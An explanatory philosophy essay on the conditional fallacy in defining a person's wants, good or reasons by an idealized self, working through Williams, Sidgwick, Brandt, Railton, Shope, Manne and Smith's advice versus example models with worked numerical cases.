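# The conditional fallacy in definitions of what a person wants by an idealized self

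## Why define wants through a better-informed self

People often want things they would stop wanting if they knew more. Many philosophers have therefore defined what is good for a person, or what the person has reason to do, by the wants of an idealized self, a version of that person who is better informed, better at reasoning, or both. The most common version is the full-information account. Norlin (1995), in *Review of Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes it roughly as the view that what is good for someone is what she would want for herself if she fully grasped, in thought and in imagination, her situation and the lives open to her. Some AI researchers have proposed goals for AI systems along the same lines.

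The conditional fallacy is an objection to defining what a person wants by what an idealized version of them would want. Idealizing a person can change their wants, or the facts that bear on those wants, so the ideal version's wants may be no guide to what the original person wants. How serious the objection is depends on why anyone looks past a person's actual wants.

### The gin and the petrol

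The standard case comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is actually petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it.

Williams considered a man who wants gin and believes that a bottle of petrol contains it. He granted that if the man drinks, this desire and belief explain his action just as reasons ordinarily do. Yet it is very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol, and more natural to say that he wrongly thinks he has one. Williams concluded that the man has no reason, because he wanted an account of reasons to cover the agent's rationality as well as the explanation of his behaviour. He described the mistake in two ways. The man's desire to drink what is in this bottle exists only because of a false belief.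 His desire for gin does not depend on a false belief, but he is wrong to think that this bottle will satisfy it.

Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, retells the story with a glass and treats the person's wish to drink from it as based on a wish for a gin and tonic. Once the person learns what is really in the glass, they should no longer want to drink it, though they still want a gin and tonic.

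This case is easy because the man is mistaken about means, as Sobel (2009) observes in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, and does not have to revise anything he wants for its own sake. Sobel's own examples are harder. In one, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart. She doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail and be bad for her. In another, someone has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, though they would love it and so benefit from eating it.

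One can still try to handle such cases using only people's actual wants. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, gives authority only to people's current wants for things as ends in themselves. On his view, if someone gets what she thought she wanted and is disappointed, that is a sign that she never had an underlying want for it. Most theorists in this debate have gone further and allowed better information to add or remove underlying wants. The trouble with idealization begins with that step, because a procedure that can correct a person's ends can also replace them.

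### Sidgwick, Brandt and Williams

Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, started from Hobbes's view that a man calls good whatever he desires. An obvious difficulty is that a person may drink champagne knowing that it will disagree with him. Sidgwick answered that the drinker foresees the bad effects without feeling them in advance, so knowing about them barely weakens his desire. He therefore took the desirable to be what a person would desire, if he thought it attainable, given a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having it would be like. He included the condition about attainability because prudent people learn to suppress their desires for fine weather or perfect health without thinking these things any less good.

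Something can turn out as forecast and still be a bad choice because of its consequences, so Sidgwick also needed to define a person's good on the whole. He considered defining it as what one would seek if one foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of seeking it, but found this insufficient. He argued that a lack of later regret proves little, because some conduct changes people's desires until they prefer the lesser good to the greater. A man might live till death as a "contented pig" when he could have been something better. Sidgwick's final version defines a person's future good as what he would *now* want overall if he accurately foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of every course open to him.

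Sidgwick saw that a change in someone's desires can make that person a poor judge of the choice that caused it. His wording guards against changes that come from living through a choice, but not against changes that the perfect forecast itself might cause. He thought the definition admissible, and liked that it contains only facts about what someone does or would desire, with no judgment of value. But he found it closer to common sense to add a dictate of reason, so that a person's good becomes what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason.

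In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed replacing talk of the good with talk of what is "rationally desired", which he explained through a procedure meant to exclude value judgments. Sennett describes the procedure in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. A person repeatedly confronts a desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, though it is narrower than any actual therapy. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or arise from it. Brandt ruled out the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because any of these could bring someone's values into the result.

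Some desires take hold so firmly in childhood that no amount of information will change them, and Brandt accepted that these count as rational. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater who knows the dangers then has a rational desire to eat, and an alcoholic who has lost his family and his job has a rational desire to drink. This objection is serious if "rationally desired" is meant to replace "good". The consequence follows directly from Brandt's account, which allows desires to be criticized only on the basis of facts and logic.

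Williams's account of reasons for action starts from what he called the agent's motivational set, which includes desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. In his later formulation, in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (Williams 1995), a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach the conclusion to do it "by a sound deliberative route" from the motivations he already has. This is internalism about reasons. As stated, it gives a necessary condition for having a reason, not a full definition.

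Williams understood deliberation broadly, to include finding the most convenient means to an end, ordering several aims in time so that they fit together, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what would make an evening entertaining when one knows only that one wants entertainment. Imagining an outcome concretely can also remove the desire for it or create a new desire. Williams conceded that no fixed boundary separates rational thought from inspiration and conversion, but he did not count this against his view.

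The deliberation must still start from the person's own motives. In an example Williams took from Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family of soldiers presses him to join the army, but he hates everything about military life. If no deliberation from his own motives leads to enlisting, he has no internal reason to enlist, whatever his family says about its honour. Williams also concluded that a man who needs medicine but has no interest in his health has no internal reason to take it, provided that his indifference rests on no false belief and that no deliberation could remove it. He added that we can seldom know that these conditions hold.

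The three accounts idealize different features of a person. Sidgwick improves a person's knowledge of consequences and power to imagine them, but keeps the present dispositions that respond to the forecast. Brandt supplies vividly presented facts and logic, and keeps any desire that these cannot change. Williams mainly improves the person's reasoning, and keeps any commitments that sound deliberation would not disturb. He requires much less information than the other two. As Sobel notes, the agent must be free of false belief but need not know everything. A fact the agent has never heard of can give him a reason, though Williams thought its relevance had to be "fairly close and immediate". Williams's idealized self may therefore differ from the actual person only in one corrected belief, such as what a bottle contains, while a self with Sidgwick's perfect forecast of every possible course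 of life would differ greatly from any actual person.

### Wants, welfare and reasons

These accounts also define different things. Sidgwick and Brandt sought to define what is good for someone, while Williams sought to define what someone has reason to do. A well-informed person may want to give up a great deal for her children, and on a view like Williams's this gives her a reason to do so even if the sacrifice is bad for her. Sidgwick set such cases aside by counting only what a man desires for himself. Conversely, medicine may be good for the man who does not care about his health, even though he has no internal reason to take it.

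What a person *wants* is a third matter, and in the plainest sense it can be defined without an ideal self. The man with the bottle wants to drink what is in it, and this fact about his psychology explains why he reaches for the tonic. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) accordingly distinguishes a person's "subjective interests", meaning his wants or desires, conscious or not, from what is good for him.

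We also say, in a looser sense, that the man did not *really* want that drink. On Sobel's analysis, a desire based on a mistaken belief is for the thing as the person imagines it, and only a desire that accurate information would sustain or create is truly for the thing as it is. He grants that it still makes sense to say the misinformed person has the desire, but he argues that informed desires fit their objects better and deserve more authority for that reason.

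Most of the philosophical debate concerns welfare and reasons, but its structure carries over to wants. Anyone who defines what a person really wants by what she would want after some improvement has to show that the improvement preserves the relevant wants. The standard for a successful definition carries over less easily. We can readily say that pineapple would be good for someone who has never desired it, but saying that he already wants it, in any sense, takes further argument, because a claim about his wants has to fit his present psychology in a way that a claim about his welfare need not.

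### A, A+ and what would be so

The later literature uses Railton's notation, in which A is the actual person and A+ is the same person after idealization. Railton's A+ has full information about himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in reasoning from ends to means.

Statements about A+ are subjunctive conditionals, which have the form "if this were so, that would be so." For example, "If someone switched this kettle on, the water would boil within a few minutes" can be true of a cold kettle that nobody is going to touch. It is true because of how things are now, with the element intact, the socket live and water in the kettle. Similarly, a claim about A+ can be true even if nobody ever becomes ideal. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, states the simplest definition of reasons in this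 form: A has a reason to do something if and only if, were A fully informed and fully rational, she would be motivated to do it. This definition gives the right answer for the man with the bottle. If he were fully informed and fully rational, he would know about the petrol and have no motivation to drink it.

Switching on a kettle doesn't change its wiring, but giving a person full information is a much larger intervention. Phrasing the definition as a conditional doesn't guarantee that A+, the fully informed version of a person A, will still have the features of A that matter.

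### Evidence or definition

Suppose a friend wonders what to give A and asks what A would choose if she knew all the options. The friend is using A+ as evidence of what A already wants or would benefit from. Someone who uses A+ as a definition holds that the imagined choice is what *makes* the gift good for A. In Sobel's terms, the relevant desires ground a person's good and do not merely track it. *Ideal Decisions* (2005), a blog post, presents the choice between these two views as a version of the Euthyphro dilemma, which asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Is something in my interest because my idealized self would choose it, or would he choose it because it is in my interest?

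Anyone who defines a person's wants through an idealized self needs to explain why they idealize. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues for this with the example of a watch. Checking a watch's batteries makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and there would be no reason to check. Enoch therefore asks why, if a person's wants create their good, we shouldn't use the wants they already have. Sobel quotes this passage in order to answer it.

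Sobel replies that the idealization is meant to capture independent facts about what each option would be like, not about which is best. A careful test of someone's favourite ice cream might cleanse the palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure the taster is equally hungry each time. The designer can do all this without knowing which flavour will win. Enoch disputes the reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's reply explains why A+ should know what the options are like, but it supports only the changes to A+ that an accurate view of the options requires. He accepts that an idealization that cannot provide such a view loses this defence.

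The conditional fallacy threatens a friend who chooses a gift by asking what a better-informed recipient would want much less than it threatens a philosopher who defines a person's good by what that better-informed self would want. Railton treats the disturbance that idealization causes as a measurement problem, like that of a thermometer that slightly warms a small sample of water. A chemist who knows about the warming can correct the reading. Railton also remarks that merely asking people to reflect on their preferences tends to change what they express. He can treat the disturbance this way because he holds that facts about A's own constitution and circumstances, not the wants of A's idealized self, A+, make a claim about A's good true. Someone who defines A's good by A+'s wants has no independent fact to correct toward. Under that definition, if idealization changes the wants, A's good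 must change too, so one clear case in which it doesn't is enough to refute the account.

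## How the conditional fallacy arises

Defining a person's wants by an idealized self is one example of defining something by what would happen in circumstances that may never come about. Philosophers have done the same for colour, fragility, ability and moral wrongness, and all of these definitions can go wrong in the same way. Robert Shope named the mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978) and found it in many fields. Robertson notes that reasons for action were not among them, but Robert Johnson and others later extended the objection to reasons.

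### The general form

These definitions share a pattern that Suikkanen calls the Basic Equation in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*: X is F if and only if X would be G if it were in circumstances C. F is the property the philosopher wants to define, C is the imagined situation, and G is the property X would have there. In a definition of redness, C is a situation in which normal observers look at X in standard conditions, and G is looking red to them. In a definition of goodness, X is an option, C is a situation in which fully rational and informed agents have that option, and G is being desired by them.

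Mark Johnston's example of a shy chameleon shows what can go wrong. The chameleon is green when it sits unobserved on a leaf, but it blushes bright red whenever anyone looks at it. So if normal observers looked at it in good light, it would look red to them. The definition above therefore implies that the chameleon is red even when unobserved, which is absurd. The definition gives the wrong result because the observation meant to reveal the chameleon's colour changes it.

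The chameleon satisfies the conditional without having the property. The reverse also happens. Suppose someone defines a fragile glass as one that would break if struck, and suppose a guardian spirit would harden a certain glass the moment anything hit it. Until then the glass is as thin as any other, so it is fragile, but it would not break if struck. An old analysis of ability, which G. E. Moore discussed in 1912, fails in the same way as the chameleon case. On that analysis, a person can do something if she would succeed were she to choose to do it. An unconscious woman meets this condition for standing up, even though she can't stand up now. If she chose to stand she would succeed, because she would have to be conscious to choose anything.

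Suikkanen's full formula also contains the words "and just because", which make the conditional the explanation of why X is F, so a definition can also fail by giving the wrong explanation. Suppose a second shy chameleon is already red because it is sitting on a red flower. If people looked at it, it would look red, so the definition gives the right answer. But it would look red because of the blush, which has nothing to do with its colour now. A definition of this kind can be right about a case by luck, so even many correct verdicts don't show that its explanation is correct.

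### Shope on rational desires

Shope (1978) applied his complaint to idealized desires in a companion paper, *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, which examined two attempts to separate rational desires from irrational ones. John Rawls had appealed to the plan of life a person would choose with full deliberative rationality, meaning careful reflection in light of the relevant facts. Brandt had appealed to the desires that would survive his cognitive psychotherapy. Shope found both definitions unsatisfactory, mainly because they include subjunctive conditionals.

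Shope's remarks on Brandt show how the fallacy can arise in a treatment designed to be neutral. A person may come to believe something out of prejudice and later find evidence that it is true, which gives the belief rational grounds it didn't have before. Shope held that a desire can gain rational grounds in the same way, and that Brandt ignored this possibility. Take a man who wants to become a surgeon only because he envies his brother. If he confronted all the facts about surgery as vividly as Brandt requires, he might still want to become one, but now because the work would suit him. Brandt's test would then count his present desire as rational, even though it lacks the good grounds that the treatment would supply. Shope wanted to stress how little the facts influence the actual desire, whereas Brandt stressed that they would influence the treated desire as much as they could.

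The obvious remedy is to replace the conditionals with an account of how a person's beliefs and desires have actually caused one another. Shope found this attractive and tentatively proposed some definitions based on it. But they raised so many further problems that he gave up on an informative definition for the time being and treated rationality as a state or disposition that philosophers had only partly described.

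### What can depend on what

*Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* (Hyun 2015) quotes Johnson's 1999 statement of the fallacy, which covers all these cases. On Johnson's account, someone commits the fallacy by overlooking dependencies between what is being defined and the two halves of the conditional that defines it. For instance, a person may obviously have a reason to do something even though the "if" half of the conditional is incompatible with the "then" half. That makes the conditional false, so the definition wrongly implies that she has no such reason.

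Hyun uses two invented people to argue that Kate Manne's account of reasons commits the conditional fallacy. Manne holds that a person has a reason to do something only if she would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal advisor had reasoned with her about what to do. The advisor is a human being who has all the relevant information, is wise and as rational as a human can be, and wishes her well. In this account, the imagined circumstance C is only a conversation with the advisor.

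Ms. Introvert gets lonely if she goes too long without talking to anyone, but each conversation exhausts her for weeks, and more than one in a month makes her miserable. She has seen nobody for a long time and is lonely, and her best friend from high school is in town, so she has an excellent reason to call. But if an ideal advisor first reasoned with her about it, she would already have had enough company and would not want to call at all. Mrs. Prideful becomes depressed and loses all her ordinary concerns whenever she deals with anyone far more rational than she is. She is now famished and has a reason to eat a snack, but after talking with the ideal advisor she would have no motivation to eat.

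The definition fails differently in the two cases. The conversation ends Ms. Introvert's loneliness and with it her reason to call, so the imagined circumstance changes the reason that Manne's account is about. Mrs. Prideful is still hungry after her conversation and would still benefit from the snack, so she keeps her reason and loses only her motivation. Making sure that the idealized person keeps all her original reasons therefore deals with only the first case.

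### Wants that disappear

These characters are peculiar, but full information would remove everybody's desire to learn relevant facts, because they would already know them. Someone halfway through a detective novel wants to learn who the murderer is, but her fully informed self already knows and so doesn't want to find out.

Sobel made this point against Sidgwick's account of a person's good, in a 2001 paper that Robertson discusses. Sobel argued that learning something can be good for a person in itself, even though her fully informed self wouldn't want any more information. The argument assumes that Sidgwick defined a person's good by the desires of a fully informed version of her, which is how Sobel appears to read him. Robertson finds the same conflict in the simple definition of A's reasons by the motivations of a fully informed and rational A, because being fully informed is incompatible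 with being motivated to gather information. Even if A has a reason to go to the library and look something up, the definition implies that she has none.

A defender might answer that the idealized self, A+, is glad to have her knowledge and would hate to lose it, and that this is enough to make knowledge good for A. The reply has some force where A values the knowledge itself. But it doesn't explain why the trip to the library is good for A, because A+ can value what she knows without wanting to go and look it up. It also does little to explain why reading the novel is good for its reader, since part of what she wants is to find out what happens.

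The man with the petrol is in the same position. He has a good reason to check what is in front of him, but after a conversation with a fully informed advisor he would know it was petrol and would no longer be motivated to check. Manne anticipated this sort of worry and suggested dividing conversations more finely. In a shorter conversation, the advisor says only that the liquid is not what the man thinks and asks whether he would like to know more. At the end of that conversation, he does want to check. Hyun accepts this as a plausible answer for the man with the petrol but not for the other two cases, because we can stipulate that even the briefest exchange exhausts Ms. Introvert and that Mrs. Prideful becomes depressed at once.

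Improvements in rationality remove wants as well. In a well-known case of Johnson's, a man has the delusion that he is James Bond, which gives him a reason to see a psychiatrist. If he were fully rational, he would not have the delusion and would have no motivation to see a psychiatrist about it. But the deluded man may not want to see one either, since he thinks he is a healthy secret agent. His case counts against idealized-self definitions of reasons or welfare. The person on her way to the library already wants to look something up, so her case also counts against the claim that what she *really* wants is what A+ would want.

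The wants that disappear depend on what the idealization supplies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) lists conditions that different philosophers have proposed, including full information or freedom from relevant false belief, completed cognitive psychotherapy, vivid awareness of all relevant contingencies, faultless deliberation, practical rationality and ideal virtue. A person idealized in any of these ways no longer needs whatever would have helped her get there. A fully informed person no longer wants to inquire, a perfectly virtuous person has no use for a plan to control her temper, and someone who has completed cognitive psychotherapy doesn't want to begin it. Wants for self-improvement are therefore most at risk, which is awkward for theories that define a person's good by an improved version of her.

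Whole groups can lose wants in the same way. Nicholas Southwood has proposed that an act is wrong if and only if we would agree to live by a common code forbidding it, were we all perfectly rational in deliberating together. Suikkanen tests this on the practice of settling disagreements by coercion. Perfectly rational deliberators settle their disagreements by argument, and they all know that none of them will ever use force. A rule against coercion would resolve no conflict among them, and it would make their code longer and harder to teach. So they would probably leave it out, and Southwood's theory would imply that coercion is not wrong among us, who do use force. Southwood has replied that a closer look at what moral principles are for can save his theory. Suikkanen's claim that the deliberators would leave the rule out is the step most open to doubt, since it rests on a small saving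 in the effort of teaching the code. But even if that step fails, people who don't have a certain kind of problem are poor guides to the rules needed by people who do.

Idealizing less may avoid some cases of the fallacy but not others. Robertson argues that Williams's account handles the library case, because it requires a person to be informed and rational only about the matter at hand. Someone who knows what she will lose through her ignorance, and reasons well from that, can be motivated to look things up. But Robertson also offers a case against this modest idealization. Emma has a brain condition that makes her unable to deliberate soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it also causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can deliberate soundly in even a single case. Emma seems to have a reason to take it. A version of her who could deliberate soundly, even about this one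 question, would want to avoid it. Robertson calls the example contrived and leaves open whether it succeeds. If it does, even a small improvement is enough to produce the fallacy when a person's reason depends on lacking exactly that improvement.

### Wants that appear

Idealization can also create wants that the actual person would do badly to adopt. A+, the ideal version of A, would correctly believe that she is ideal, but it doesn't follow that A ought to believe this about herself. Because A+ knows that she makes no errors of reasoning, she may want to act on her first answer, decline a second opinion and sign a contract without showing it to a lawyer. If A took on these wants without the abilities that justify them, she would soon be in trouble. The same goes for a hot-tempered squash player whose calm ideal self would want to walk over and shake hands after a defeat. If the actual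 player walked over, he would hit his opponent.

Idealizing a person can remove wants or add them, and each change undermines a different half of a definition. The claim that A has a reason to do something *only if* A+ would be motivated to do it fails when A has a reason but A+ lacks the motivation, as with the library. The claim that A has a reason to do something *if* A+ would be motivated to do it fails when A+ has the motivation but A lacks the reason, as with the unread contract. Sidgwick and Brandt offered full definitions, which are open to both failures. Williams, in the version that gives only a necessary condition for having a reason, is open only to the first. So is Manne, which is why all of Hyun's cases involve a missing motivation.

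### A worked example

A small calculation shows where the reasoning goes wrong. Ana must take one of two drugs, X or Y. One works for her and the other does nothing, and on her evidence each is equally likely to be the right one. The right drug is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0. A test would tell her which drug is right, but taking it would subtract 1 from the value she gets.

If Ana picks a drug without testing, she has a one-in-two chance of getting 10, so the expected value of her choice is 5. If she tests first, she is certain to take the right drug and ends up with 9, which is 10 minus the 1 she loses by testing, so she should test.

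Ana+, the idealized version of Ana, knows all the relevant facts, including which drug suits her. If she takes that drug without testing, she gets 10. If she pays for the test first, she learns nothing and gets 9, so she would not test.

| | Chooses without testing | Tests, then chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who does not know which drug suits her | 5 | 9 |
| Ana+, who knows | 10 | 9 |

On the example model, a person, A, should want or do what her idealized self, A+, would want or do in A+'s own position. The model is so called because it treats A+ as an example for A to follow. It implies that Ana should test if and only if Ana+ would. Ana+ would not test, so the model wrongly implies that Ana should not.

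Every step before the last is sound. Ana+ is better informed than Ana, she wants the same thing (the right drug at the least cost) and her arithmetic is correct. The mistake is to apply her answer to Ana. A test's value is the value of choosing with its result minus the value of choosing without it. For Ana that is 9 minus 5, a gain of 4. For Ana+ it is 9 minus 10, a loss of 1. The test is valuable to Ana because of her ignorance, which the "if" clause of the conditional removes before the question of testing is considered.

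Partial information can have the same effect. Suppose Ana had somewhat better evidence, and gave the more promising drug a probability *p* of being the right one. Choosing without the test would be worth 10*p* and testing would still be worth 9, so she should test whenever *p* is below 0.9. A version of Ana who is 80 per cent sure would test (9 against 8), but one who is 95 per cent sure would not (9 against 9.5). Each is right about her own situation, but the Ana who is only 50 per cent sure should not copy the second and skip the test.

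One could object that Ana+'s refusal to test is no mistake about Ana. If Y is in fact the right drug, and "should" refers to whatever would turn out best, then Ana should take Y straight away, since that brings her 10 and testing brings her only 9. This is correct for that sense of "should", but the example concerns what it makes sense for Ana to do with the evidence she has, and she can choose "the drug that suits me" only by guessing or testing. The objection also doesn't apply to Sobel's version of the case, in which finding something out is good for a person in itself. There the inquiry is part of what would turn out best for her, and her fully informed self still has no wish to undertake it.

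### When a changed want is not a mistake

Full-information accounts are meant to change some of a person's wants. They might remove a want to drink petrol, for example, or add a want for pineapple in someone who has never tasted it. It is therefore not suspicious in itself that an idealized self wants different things, and the number of wants that appear or disappear does not show whether a definition has failed.

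A better guide is whether the reason the want changed also applies to the actual person. The liquid is petrol, and would harm the man, whether or not he knows it. Ana+ refuses the test because she already knows which drug suits her, but Ana doesn't. The deluded man's rational self stays away from the psychiatrist because he has no delusion, but the actual man has one. A+'s changed want is at least a candidate for what A really wants if it changed because of a fact about the options that A also faces, but not if it changed because of a fact that idealization has made true only of A+.

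This guide doesn't settle every case. If A+ has tasted pineapple a thousand times to be fully informed about it, and is indifferent to it, her indifference might reflect what pineapple is like or what eating so much of it has done to her. The guide also doesn't fix the original definition, which makes whatever A+ wants authoritative, whatever her reasons. Anyone who uses the guide to accept some of A+'s wants and reject others has added a condition to that definition.

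Shope mainly blames the use of subjunctive conditionals, which is a little too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a conditional account that cannot fail: if someone has a reason to do something, she would be motivated to do it if she were motivated to do everything she actually has reason to do. This is true of everyone but uninformative, because the imagined circumstances already include the answer. A definition becomes informative by describing the idealized person without mentioning the answer, as Brandt tried to do with facts and logic alone. But then the idealization may change the features on which the answer depends.

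How much the counterexamples matter depends on how someone uses A+. Robertson and Sobel agree that Williams intended his claim about reasons as a necessary truth, so a merely possible person like Emma is enough to refute it, however strange she is. Someone who only wants a workable guide to what people want can ignore Emma and Mrs. Prideful, because no one like them will ever exist, but can't ignore Ana, because her situation is ordinary. People ask questions, take tests, read reviews and try things on because they don't yet know what they want to know, and a fully informed self would see no point in doing these things.

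## Asking the idealized self for advice instead of following its example

The main repair to idealized-self definitions is to ask what A+, the idealized version of a person A, would want for A, instead of what she would want for herself. A fully informed A+ wants no more information for herself, and a perfectly calm A+ has no temper to control, but she can see that A knows less or is angrier, and so can want different things for A.

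### What A+ would want A to want

Peter Railton built this repair into his 1986 definition of a person's good. In *Moral Realism* he asks what A+, the idealized version of a person A, would want his non-idealized self to want, or more generally to seek, if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances. Roughly, a person's good is what he would have himself pursue if he understood what he was doing.

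Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. His idealized self, Lonnie-Plus, knows all this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help. So Lonnie-Plus might want to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place, and clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie.

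A fully informed Lonnie would still be dehydrated and would want clear liquids for himself too, so this example doesn't show why Railton needed such elaborate wording. Railton explains in a footnote that A+ presumably wants no more information for himself, but might want to want more if he were put in the place of the less informed A.

Asking what A+ would want A to *want* causes a small difficulty. Suppose an insomniac lies awake because she is so desperate to sleep. Her idealized self would want her to sleep, but might also want her to stop wanting it and stop trying. On a strict reading of the definition, sleep would then not be good for her. Railton loosens the wording a little when he discusses Lonnie, allowing that Lonnie-Plus might only want to act in a way that would satisfy a want for clear liquids. The difficulty goes away if one asks instead what A+ would want A to do or to have.

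### Smith's two models

The philosopher Michael Smith named the two ways of using an idealized self in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and "Internal Reasons" (1995). He was defining what people have reason to do, whereas Railton was defining what is good for them. Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, describes the choice as one between following the advice of our idealized selves and following the example they set. With φ standing for any action, the two models are:

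*Example model:* A should φ if and only if A+ would want A+ to φ in A+'s circumstances.

*Advice model:* A should φ if and only if A+ would want A to φ in A's circumstances.

The same ideal person forms the desire in both formulas, with the same knowledge and powers of reasoning. The formulas differ only in whose situation the desire is about.

Southwood points out in *Contractualism for Us As We Are* that the word "advice" is a little misleading, because wanting someone to do something is different from advising her to do it. No one has to speak to A or persuade her of anything. Tubert adds that the relevant desire is one that A+ would express in sincere advice. This is meant to deal with cases like a therapist who tells a couple to give up sex in the hope that they will have more of it. The therapist is managing the couple's behaviour and isn't advising them in Tubert's sense.

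A review of Smith's paper in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service puts the advice model in everyday terms by saying that it is better to ask my calmer self what he would do if he were me than to ask what I would do if I were him. This wording can mislead, because if my calmer self became me in every respect, he would lose his calm and do whatever I am about to do. A+ has to keep her own knowledge and judgment while she considers what A should do. García Duque (2019), in *The Concept of 'Rationality' in the Practical Sphere*, explains Smith's version of this with two worlds. The ideal self, in the evaluating world, forms a desire about what the actual self should do in the evaluated world.

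### The squash player

Smith argues for the advice model mainly with a story adapted from Gary Watson. A player has just suffered a humiliating defeat at squash and is so angry that he wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would have no such desire and would want to show good sportsmanship by walking over to shake the winner's hand. According to Smith, the angry player has no reason to do the same, and should instead smile politely and leave as soon as possible.

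Southwood calls the loser Alma. Invented numbers show how the two models reach different answers about her. Suppose a handshake is worth +5, a blow −50 and leaving the court 0. Suppose also that if Alma goes up to the winner, she has a 90 per cent chance of hitting the winner and a 10 per cent chance of shaking hands. The expected value of going over is then 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−50) = −44.5. Alma+, her ideal self, is certain to shake hands.

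| | Goes up to the winner | Leaves the court |
|---|---|---|
| Alma | −44.5 | 0 |
| Alma+ | 5 | 0 |

On the example model, we look at what Alma+ would want for herself. She prefers 5 to 0, so the model implies that Alma should go over. On the advice model, Alma+ compares the two figures in Alma's row and wants Alma to leave, since 0 is better than −44.5.

The advice would change if Alma's temper improved. If the chance that she lashes out is *q*, going over is worth 5(1 − *q*) − 50*q*, or 5 − 55*q*. This is above zero only when *q* is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If her chance of lashing out were 5 per cent, going over would be worth 2.25, so she should go and shake hands.

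A defender of the example model can't get the same result by adding Alma's temper to the circumstances and asking what a fully rational Alma would do in an uncontrollable rage. In a reply to John McDowell that Tubert quotes, Bernard Williams pointed out that the *phronimos*, Aristotle's person of practical wisdom, can't be in circumstances that include the agent's own failings. Williams added that someone who knows he lacks self-control has good reason to avoid some things that a temperate person could safely do. Tubert concludes that the description needs two people, one who deliberates soundly and one who doesn't.

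García Duque is unconvinced that the two models differ. He asks why the ideal self shouldn't just advise the handshake. We teach children to be good losers, and many angry players control themselves. If Alma can stop to think about what to do, perhaps she can follow the best advice. He also finds it odd that an ideal self would do one thing and recommend another.

That last point isn't odd, since a doctor who doesn't have diabetes takes no insulin but prescribes it for patients who do. García Duque is right that many losers can shake hands, but if Alma is one of them, the figures in her row are different, and the two models agree about her because she resembles Alma+ in the relevant respect. The models still disagree about anyone whose temper is bad enough. His question about whether A+ could simply recommend the best thing A *could* do is harder, and it comes up again with Professor Procrastinate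 below.

Even when a person has enough self-control to copy his ideal self, doing so can leave him worse off. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, describes someone who wants only to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. Eating an apple would bring him more pleasure in the long run than eating a chocolate, so his ideal self would eat the apple. But the sight of the chocolate makes the actual man want it more, and he can resist only by doing something painful, such as pinching himself. Suppose the apple is worth 10 to him, the chocolate 7 and the pain of resisting −4. His ideal self would get 10 from choosing the apple, but he would get only 6, so he should eat the chocolate.

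### What A+ has to hold fixed

The advice model works only if A+ takes some things about A's mind as given, and its defenders have to say which. If A+ took nothing about A's mind as given, she would give Alma the same advice she would give herself. If she took everything as given and treated all of A's wants as worth satisfying, the model would imply that the man in Williams's example, who thinks a bottle of petrol contains gin, should drink from it.

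Smith holds some tastes fixed. Suppose that you prefer wine and he prefers beer, and you tell him that the very good wine at the local wine bar is a reason to go there after work. He can reply that this may be a reason for you but isn't one for him, because his preference for beer is part of the circumstances in which he has to choose.

Smith especially needs this move because he argued in the 1990s that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires. Otherwise, he thought, those desires would be too arbitrary to justify anything. If tastes didn't count as part of a person's circumstances, his view would seem to require everyone's ideal self to prefer the same drink. If tastes do count, two ideal selves can agree that wine drinkers should go to the wine bar and beer drinkers should go somewhere else. Smith now thinks his original argument for convergence fails, but he has offered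 a new argument for a similar view.

A taste for beer and a violent temper both count as circumstances, but for different reasons. Alma's temper matters because of what it will cause if she goes near the winner. Alma+ can allow for it as she would for a wet floor, without thinking that it deserves any consideration in itself. The taste for beer matters because it helps determine which evening would be good for the person who has it. Ignorance, like a temper, matters because it limits what a person can do. In the drug-test example, Ana+ will want Ana to take the test only if she treats Ana's ignorance as fixed and doesn't just wish that Ana would happen to pick the right drug.

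Tubert notes that Smith counts some desires as circumstances and excludes others without saying how to tell them apart. She proposes separating unmotivated desires from motivated ones. An *unmotivated* desire doesn't rest on another desire, such as waking up with a strong wish to be at the beach. A *motivated* desire depends on another through reasoning, such as the wish to take the number 5 bus because it goes to the beach. If the bus doesn't go there, the wish to take it should disappear. On Tubert's definition, A has a reason to do something if and only if a version of A who deliberates soundly would advise A to do it in A's circumstances. Those circumstances include A's abilities and unmotivated desires.

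Tubert leaves motivated desires open to criticism because they can go wrong. The original desire may have faded while the desire it produced remains, or a false belief or a mistake in reasoning may connect the two. Someone who wants a challenge might decide to climb Aconcagua, the highest mountain in South America, and give up the idea after thinking properly about how hard it would be. The man with the petrol has a motivated desire to drink from the bottle, which his advisor can disregard, and an unmotivated desire for a gin and tonic, which the advisor keeps. Tubert's proposal gives the right answer in his case and explains it well.

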